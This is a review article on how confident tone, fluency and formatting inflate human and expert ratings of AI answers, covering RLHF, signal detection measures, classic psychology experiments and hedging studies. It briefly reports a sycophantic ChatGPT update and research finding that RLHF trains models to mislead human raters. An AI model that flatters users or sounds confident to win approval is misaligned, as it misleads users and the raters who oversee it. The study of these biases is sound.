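# Assertiveness and fluency biases in expert ratings of AI-generated answers

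## What a rating of an AI answer measures and when it is inflated

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write answers that software cannot grade, so developers and researchers ask people to rate them. The raters may be paid online workers, students, ordinary users or professionals in the relevant field. Any of them may take a confident tone, smooth prose, length or tidy formatting as a sign that an answer is correct. An assertiveness or fluency bias is a shift in a judgement of correctness caused by an answer's tone or readability rather than its claims. Expertise should protect against this bias because experts can check the claims, but checking takes time, and an answer may fall outside an expert's specialty.

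Assertiveness is how confidently a text is worded, whether or not its claims are true. For example, "the bridge will hold" is more assertive than "the bridge should hold". Fluency is how easy a text is to read, and processing fluency is how easy it feels to the reader. Style is how an answer presents its claims, including its assertiveness, fluency, length and formatting. A rater is anyone who scores, compares or checks answers, and an expert rater is one with a professional qualification in the subject of the answer.

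### How people rate AI answers

Raters score an answer, choose between two answers, or mark particular errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a sample five-point scale that combines correctness and clarity in one score. A 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful.

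Developers more often collect pairwise preferences. The rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some versions also let the rater record a tie or the strength of the preference. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, not correct. A model could win every comparison and still be wrong half the time if the competing answers were worse.

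Raters can also answer yes-or-no questions about specific faults. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of online workers marked ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment-banking work, bankers chose between two AI-generated documents separately for formatting, accuracy and overall quality.

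Ratings also depend on who gives them. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, do much of the rating. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Experts also know some parts of their field better than others. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) sorted questions into those within, near and outside their own area, which is sensible because one computer scientist may know little about another's topic.

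*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had professionals compare AI-made and human-made work from their own occupation, such as documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They rated the work blind, without being told who or what had produced it. The blinding was incomplete, because the researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style alone. Texts from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes, and Grok, a rival model, occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

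Ratings also shape the models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. If raters favour long or confident answers, the training pushes the model towards them, whether or not they are more often right. RLHF is now one stage among several, as Lambert describes. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, and AI systems supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Human approval still influences training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of ChatGPT that made it markedly more flattering and readier to endorse users' doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's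 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Trials with users before the full release had looked good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that after RLHF, people approved a model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more often correct.

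### Three reasons for a high score

Suppose raters give a polished answer a 5 and a plain one a 3. The polished answer may have better content. Models that write well are often also more accurate, so raters can score polished answers higher without making a mistake.

Clear communication may also be part of the task, since a report fails if its reader cannot follow it, even if every sentence is true. The expert raters in *GDPval* often considered structure, formatting and appearance as well as correctness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best of the models tested and was particularly strong on appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. That ranking is not a mistake if the client wanted a presentable slide deck.

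Or the rater may wrongly infer from the polish that the answer is more accurate. Of the three explanations, only this one involves an error about accuracy, but the score looks the same in every case. Asking raters for their reasons helps only partly, because Hosking and colleagues note that people's own accounts are unlikely to reveal all their biases.

Inflation is the part of a rating of accuracy or quality that style causes and the content does not warrant. To measure it, researchers need two versions of an answer with the same claims and different style:

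inflation = rating of the polished version − rating of the plain version

If two answers make the same claims but are worded differently, they are equally accurate, so any difference in their accuracy ratings is error. If the raters judged overall quality instead, part of the difference may be fair credit for clear writing, so the difference is only an upper limit on the error.

Assertiveness doesn't quite fit this definition, because it can be both style and information. If a writer is less often right when saying "I am not sure", the phrase is informative and a rater is right to mark the answer down. Trusting a confident tone is a mistake when the tone carries no information about how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), lay participants estimated how likely an AI's answers were to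 be right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better.

### A panel that agrees and is still wrong

To find out whether raters are right, researchers need ground truth, a verdict on correctness that does not depend on the raters under study. It can come from an answer key, a test suite for a computer program, or an error that the researchers planted.

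In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 questions, and the answer key shows that 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong. Without seeing the key, two experts score each answer from 1 to 5 and say whether they accept it as correct. Each accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Accepted answers get 4.5 points on average and rejected ones get 2, so the mean score is 4.25. The experts reach the same verdict on 92 of the 100.

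Experts can give high scores and agree well with each other while accepting many wrong answers. Here, both experts accepted the same 13 wrong answers, and each accepted one more that the other rejected. Each expert's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers judged to be correct, is therefore 14 out of 20, or 70%. (Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate.) Overall accuracy also gives little sign of the problem. Each expert reached the right verdict on 82 answers, but someone who accepted all 100 unread would have been right on 80.

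In real data, too, raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, at 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But in a further experiment, crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short AI-written checks on what a piece of code should do. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct checks but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they reported much the same confidence in both cases.

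### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater may accept wrong answers because they look no different from right ones, or because the rater is inclined to accept almost anything. Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework from the psychology of perception, separates these two causes. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how convincing an answer has to seem before the rater accepts it, so a low criterion means readiness to accept. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, who had students judge true and false headlines, give the usual formulas. With H for the share of right items that a person accepts and F for the share of wrong items, which is the false acceptance rate:

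sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the rater is guessing, and a negative c means the rater leans towards "correct".

Now suppose someone rewrites the 100 answers in a more assertive tone without changing any claims, and each expert then accepts two more right answers and two more wrong ones. Accepted answers still average 4.5 points and rejected answers still average 2.

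| Each expert's results | Original wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 16 |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 80% |
| Right verdicts (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Mean score | 4.25 | 4.35 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.08 | −1.40 |

The ratings are inflated by a tenth of a point, which few people would notice, and the number of correct verdicts is unchanged. The experts distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but they are more willing to accept an answer.

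Their leniency is reasonable if the aim is to get the most verdicts right. When 80 of 100 answers are right, a rater with this sensitivity does so at a criterion of about −1.24, which means accepting about 15 of the 20 wrong answers. Stricter instructions would reduce that number, but to accept no more than 4 wrong answers, the same experts would have to reject about 31 of the 80 right ones. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* describes the same trade-off for family doctors, for whom a higher criterion for referring patients with possible cancer reduces both false alarms and correct referrals. Accepting fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones would require higher sensitivity, for instance through more time or closer knowledge of the subject.

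Steyvers and colleagues found a shift of this kind among 179 lay participants, who were more confident that an AI's answer was right when its explanation was longer. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", a difference too small to count as a change. Longer explanations do contain more claims, so this is not inflation in the strict sense, but the extra text did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues had a different problem. Their pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.6, which is a weak ability to tell correct checks from incorrect ones, and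 a c of about −0.3, which is a mild leaning towards acceptance.

### Which studies can show inflation

Saying that style inflates a rating means that style caused the rating to be higher, so the best evidence comes from experiments that vary the style, keep the claims the same and randomly assign which version each rater sees. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to write hedged and definite versions of each response, aiming to keep the content and level of detail the same. But a model instructed to sound unsure may also drop a claim or refuse to answer, so someone has to compare the two versions claim by claim to check that they differ only in style.

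Tests with known errors measure the false acceptance rate and, if they include right answers, sensitivity and criterion. To show that style caused the raters' mistakes, researchers would also have to vary the wording of the wrong answers. The programmers, for example, may have accepted incorrect checks only because the logic was hard to follow.

Blind comparisons with human work show which answers people prefer, and so do votes on public websites where users choose between two chatbots' answers. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 raters, about half of them from library and information science, read plans for handling research data without being told which were human-written. They rated the plans from a GPT model above the human ones. The GPT plans may have been more complete, easier to read or merely more convincing, but the ratings don't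 show which. The same uncertainty applies to a 2023 comparison in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers. Analysts can adjust such results for length, formatting and other features, but only those that have been measured.

A preference for a style also does not show that the style helps people judge correctly. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged 40 claims before and after receiving AI advice in several rhetorical patterns. The pattern they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the one that helped most ranked only in the middle of their preferences.

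## Psychology experiments on confident and fluent communicators

Psychologists were studying how tone and readability affect judgement decades before chatbots existed. Many of their experiments varied only the presentation, so they can show whether it changed people's judgements. But most participants were students, and they judged short texts, fictional advisers or lectures rather than long technical answers.

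### Ease of reading

People are slightly more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white computer screen, some in clearly visible blue or red and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearly visible ones significantly more often. This is inflation in the strict sense, because the colour of a sentence carries no information about where a city is.

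Reber and Schwarz conclude that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer. Psychologists call this the truth effect. Repetition produces it too, because people process a statement more easily the second time. Colour had a small effect of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.49 for repetition across 70 studies. People can also learn to associate ease with falsehood. When Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this, they found the usual link harder to reverse with repetition than with colour contrast.

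Readability also affects what people think of a writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that this backfires. In the first, 71 undergraduates each read an excerpt from an application for graduate study in English, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. Some read the original, while others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7, a confident rejection, to 7, a confident acceptance, the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the most complex −2.1.

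The students may simply have been marking down clumsy prose produced by the thesaurus, so Oppenheimer tried other methods. He simplified a sociology dissertation abstract by the same mechanical procedure, and readers rated its author's intelligence at 4.80 on a seven-point scale, against 4.26 for the original. Students who read the simpler of two translations of Descartes also rated the author more intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was. When Oppenheimer printed an unchanged essay in a hard-to-read font, the author's rated intelligence fell from 4.50 to 4.04.

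The statistical evidence is weaker than these results suggest. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Oppenheimer reports that the first experiment met this standard, but the test statistic he prints corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. By ordinary two-sided tests, the main comparisons in all four experiments have p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10, though the differences are all in the same direction. Another limitation is that the students were judging the author, not whether the text was true.

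A fifth experiment gave the opposite result. Oppenheimer found that students who read an application essay printed with low toner rated its author more intelligent than students who read a clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0). He thinks readers noticed that the difficulty had an obvious, irrelevant cause and overcorrected for it. The experiment had only 27 students, so the result is only suggestive.

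### Confident advisers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. According to Wake Forest University's early announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were correct on the same number of the 24 stocks, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

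In the last of the three experiments, the adviser's confidence also influenced how many correct predictions the students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In ordinary life, confidence and accuracy often do go together, though sometimes only weakly. The heuristic misled people in these experiments because the researchers had removed that link.

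Confidence can become a disadvantage when a mistake is visible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript, in which a witness was either certain or uncertain and either did or did not get a time wrong by an hour and a half. The students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. In a second experiment, 103 participants first favoured the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, then switched after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

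MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain the reversal by a presumption of calibration, meaning that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy. The ability to use that evidence seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not.

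Raters of AI answers usually lack such evidence or have to work for it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this situation in *Cheap talk and credibility*. In their second study, 377 people, over 90% of them students, estimated the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each first guess, they received an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Better guesses earned more lottery tickets for a $100 prize. Each participant had a randomly assigned adviser who was either very confident (about 95% sure on average) or not (about 30%), and either always right or always wrong.

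The researchers also varied what participants could learn about the adviser's accuracy. One group found out after each photograph how close the adviser had been, a second never found out, and a third could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. The table shows the adviser's average credibility on a five-point scale and persuasiveness, which is how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate as a share of the gap between that estimate and their own.

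| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility of confident and unconfident advisers | Persuasiveness of confident and unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 and 3.62 (no significant difference) | 0.72 and 0.63 (no significant difference) |
| None | 3.54 and 3.20 | 0.93 and 0.60 |
| For a price | No significant difference | 0.77 and 0.54 |

People who got free feedback relied mainly on accuracy and gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. People without feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed the confident ones. In the group that had to pay for feedback, which is the most relevant to rating, confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, although the confident advisers were wrong just as often.

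Studies conflict on which people are less swayed by confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers are an exception, often seeing moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But Price and Stone found signs that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Reflectiveness and enjoyment of effortful thinking are not identical traits, but the results give little reason to assume that a thoughtful rater will be unaffected by confidence.

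### The halo effect and the Dr Fox lecture

A good overall impression can also influence judgements that ought to be separate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were too closely related to be independent. Similarly, a rater who likes the layout of an answer might score it higher for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues saw a halo-like pattern when raters scored AI answers that did not match the question.

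Much of the experimental evidence on expressive speakers goes back to a study published in 1973, for which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to the statistics magazine Significance, they presented him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour and a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann. His lecture was full of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. According to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, the 55 people who evaluated it were 11 people at a teacher-training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course. They gave the lecture good ratings, and nobody detected the hoax.

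The result is striking, but the design was poor. No audience heard the same nonsense delivered dully, or a real lecture delivered with the same charm, so the ratings could have been due to the impressive biography rather than the delivery. The listeners were well educated, but they were not experts in game theory, the subject of the lecture.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and again obtained good ratings. They considered whether a tendency to agree with questionnaire items, unfamiliarity with the topic or the speaker's prestige might explain this. The students had enjoyed the lecture but, when asked directly, said they had not learned from it. This contradicts the original claim that Dr Fox seduced audiences into an illusion of learning. A high rating for an entertaining lecture need not mean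 that listeners thought its claims were correct.

Later researchers varied delivery and content separately. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* quotes the results of one such experiment, in which 207 students watched lectures, rated them and took a 26-question test. Ratings reflected the amount of content when the delivery was dull, but were much the same regardless of the amount when the lecturer was expressive. Students also scored higher on the test after expressive lectures, so those lectures may have deserved some of their higher ratings.

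Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two sets of data and separated the ratings into five aspects, including the lecturer's enthusiasm and knowledge. When students had no incentive to learn, expressiveness had a larger effect than content on every aspect, as a halo effect would predict. When they had an incentive, in the condition most like a real class, expressiveness affected only the ratings of enthusiasm, while content affected the ratings of knowledge. Students could therefore distinguish expressiveness from content when they had a reason to attend to the content.

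### Irrelevant neuroscience and the protection of expertise

The clearest evidence that expertise protects people comes from experiments on explanations padded with neuroscience. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings and asked how satisfying they found an explanation of each. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) describes the four types of explanation used: good or bad, each with or without logically irrelevant neuroscience.

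One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions also included brain scan evidence linking the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, but this link doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

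Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It also made good explanations less satisfying to the experts. The irrelevant neuroscience evidently influenced the students despite their class, but their group was small.

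Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the popular idea that brain images are especially persuasive. They point out that Weisberg and colleagues, whom people sometimes cite for this idea, did not test images. The neuroscience padding also changes more than style, because it adds a claim, even if an irrelevant one. People tend to prefer longer explanations, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes, but several experiments have found that length alone does not account for the appeal of the neuroscience.

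The basic effect has held up well. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction than when they rated how convincing an explanation was or gave a jury verdict. This matters for AI answers because people are not always readier to act on an explanation they find more satisfying.

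Väth and colleagues also ran their own preregistered online experiment. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but analysed 430. The least educated had no high school diploma, and the 84 most expert had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Among experts, it lowered the ratings of bad explanations.

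Yet the researchers found no significant evidence that experts were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave a mere restatement 2 or 3 points. Väth and colleagues report a larger gap in an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues (2019), where experts gave good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. Expertise therefore seems to protect against the influence of irrelevant neuroscience more reliably than it improves what signal detection theory calls sensitivity, here the ability to tell good explanations from bad.

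### Predictions for raters of AI answers

None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest when style should matter most. Readability alone probably has a small effect on judged truth, mainly when raters don't know the answer. Confident wording may matter more because it can discourage checking. A professional rating an AI answer is much like the participants who had to pay for feedback, because finding the truth means spending an hour in the literature or rerunning the calculation. If a confident tone leads the rater to skip that work, the false acceptance rate could rise even among experts who would have found the error had they looked. To test this, researchers would need to record how much raters check as well as what scores they give.

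If the witness experiments apply to raters, a rater who finds an error will penalize a confident answer more than a hedged one. But blind comparisons may limit the penalty to that answer, because raters who do not know which answers came from the same model cannot trust its next confident answer any less.

Because of the halo effect, raters who score accuracy and presentation separately may still let one score influence the other, especially if they have little incentive to study the content.

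Oppenheimer's results suggest that difficult wording lowers ratings, whereas the neuroscience experiments suggest that technical language can raise them even when it explains nothing. These results may be compatible because the experiments changed different things. Long synonyms make a simple idea harder to read, but a sentence about the frontal lobe can be easy to read and seem to supply a cause. Oppenheimer's participants also judged an applicant or author, while those in the neuroscience experiments judged an explanation. If this account is right, an AI answer that combines plain grammar with technical vocabulary could benefit from both effects. Researchers could test this by varying the vocabulary and the difficulty of the sentences separately.

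Experts may react differently. Oppenheimer suggests that they may read their own field's jargon easily and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider, but the experts in Weisberg and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to explanations with irrelevant neuroscience. So familiar terms may improve experts' ratings only if they seem relevant. There is less reason to expect experts to resist a confident tone, because the adviser and witness experiments mostly tested students. Any protection that expertise gives should also be weaker outside raters' own specialties, where they are more like the educators who listened to Dr Fox.

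## Experiments that change how an AI answer is worded

Some researchers have run similar experiments on AI answers, changing an answer's tone, length or style and comparing how people judge the versions. In most of these experiments, people trusted confidently worded answers more. But it is hard to reword a long answer without also changing its claims, and nearly all the raters so far have been lay people.

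### Factual errors and overall scores

Hosking and colleagues ran two of the most detailed studies. In the first, they asked how much a factual error lowers an answer's overall score. They collected 900 texts, some from four language models and some from the datasets that supplied the tasks. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or answered a how-to question. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. The ten kinds of error were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to do things a chatbot cannot do, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

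The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict the scores from the errors:

predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the predicted score of a text with no errors, each e is 1 if the crowdworkers marked that kind of error and 0 otherwise, and each w is the number of points that error takes off. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that predict the scores most closely. Lasso adds a penalty for large weights, so a kind of error that hardly improves the prediction gets a weight of zero.

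Six of the ten kinds of error had nonzero weights. Refusal lowered scores the most, far more than factual mistakes or misrepresentations of the request. The other four kinds each appeared in less than 1% of the texts, so their zero weights don't show that people tolerate them.

The low weight for factual mistakes does not prove that people care little about facts. The instructions asked scorers how happy they would be with each response as a user, not whether it was true. The error marks were also imperfect, and random mistakes in them would shrink the weight. The people marking errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts. Their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both texts for every kind of error.

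To test whether crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that answered a different request. The crowdworkers scored these mismatched texts below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked the mismatched texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgements, much like the halo effect.

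The people who checked for errors then gave overall scores. Their scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than those of people who had never seen the checklist, so having to look for errors changed what the overall score measured.

### Assertive and tentative versions

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues used four hidden instructions to vary the style of five models' responses. The instructions were to write "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language as if for a child, or to use long words and technical terms. Including responses written without a style instruction, there were 1,500 texts. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

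The instructions might have changed how many errors the texts actually contained, so the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group marked a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% |
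| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers marked factual errors about twice as often in the assertive texts as in the tentative ones, but the crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the tentative ones. If tone had made no difference, the crowdworkers should have marked more errors in the assertive texts. They also marked fewer misrepresentations of the request in those texts, while the researchers marked more.

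There was a similar gap for repetition, which the researchers found in 10.5% of the assertive texts and the crowdworkers in only 1.2%. Skipped fact-checking is probably not the only reason for the gap, since people can notice repetition without looking anything up. Complex language had less effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about equally often in simple and complex texts, and the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

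The study is better evidence that tone affects error marks than of how large the effect is. The experts were the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. They checked only about 60 texts for each instruction, minus refusals, so their rates correspond to roughly 6 faulty texts in the tentative set and 14 in the assertive set. The published rates also don't show whether the crowdworkers and the researchers marked the same texts. Some of the crowdworkers' marks on tentative texts may have been false alarms, so these figures aren't enough to calculate sensitivity and criterion.

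The instructions also changed more than tone. The tentative instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and excluding those refusals may have left a set of easier requests. The remaining tentative texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. For example, when asked for a sloe gin recipe, one of Cohere's models gave a recipe in the assertive version but explained how to make ordinary gin in the tentative one, so the two answers differed in much more than confidence. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may follow instructions about tone with fewer side effects.

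Assertive texts also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. These figures don't show which caused which, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. Crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, which probably raised the first figure, because a good answer is usually persuasive.

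Hosking and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Cohere's larger Command model, which was tuned on preference scores by a different method, was the least assertive for its quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so isolating the effect of RLHF would require comparing the same model with and without it. Wen and colleagues made such a comparison to study errors that people fail to notice.

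### Hedges and expressed uncertainty

Changing only the phrase that introduces an answer is a cleaner test of tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people in a simulated trivia task decided whether to rely on answers that began with different phrases. Nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Reliance was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every reported percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so small differences mean little, but the overall range is still large.

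*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on full AI answers. The researchers asked 404 crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. Half of the answers shown were wrong. Participants could look things up wherever they liked.

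One group saw AI answers that all began with a plain "Yes" or "No". A second group saw answers of which half began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge and kept the rest of each answer the same.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% vs. 80.9%) and gave more correct final answers (72.8% vs. 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. A fourth group, who saw no AI answers, got 74.2% right. This is weaker evidence against using the AI than it seems, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI got wrong half the time.

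Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who agreed with a wrong AI answer had accepted it. The table shows how often people in the two hedged groups accepted right and wrong answers, from an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues. The formulas given earlier convert those rates into sensitivity and criterion.

| Group and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
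|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

In both groups, hedges lowered the false acceptance rate because people became less ready to accept any answer. People did not become clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which makes sense because the hedges were assigned at random. Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Without AI, people gave the wrong answer to those same questions only about 35% of the time.

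Hedges also led people in the first-person group to check answers more often. They reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, and they relied less on the AI's answer when it was hedged. This fits Sah and colleagues' finding that people checked confident human advisers less often.

But first-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. If developers trained a model on these people's approval, they might remove the hedges that had helped people avoid mistakes.

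Hedges can be more helpful when they reflect the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People's confidence in the answer rose from each phrase to the next. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own probability.

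For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the chance that people had more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one rose from 0.589 with the default explanations to 0.694 with matched wording. The model's own probabilities scored 0.751 on this measure, so its default explanations had left out useful information about its uncertainty. The average gap between people's confidence and the actual share of right answers fell from 26 percentage points to 15. Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between phrases to give good results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger, but the score still averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried.

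However, people's own answers did not improve. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but did not know enough to correct them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time.

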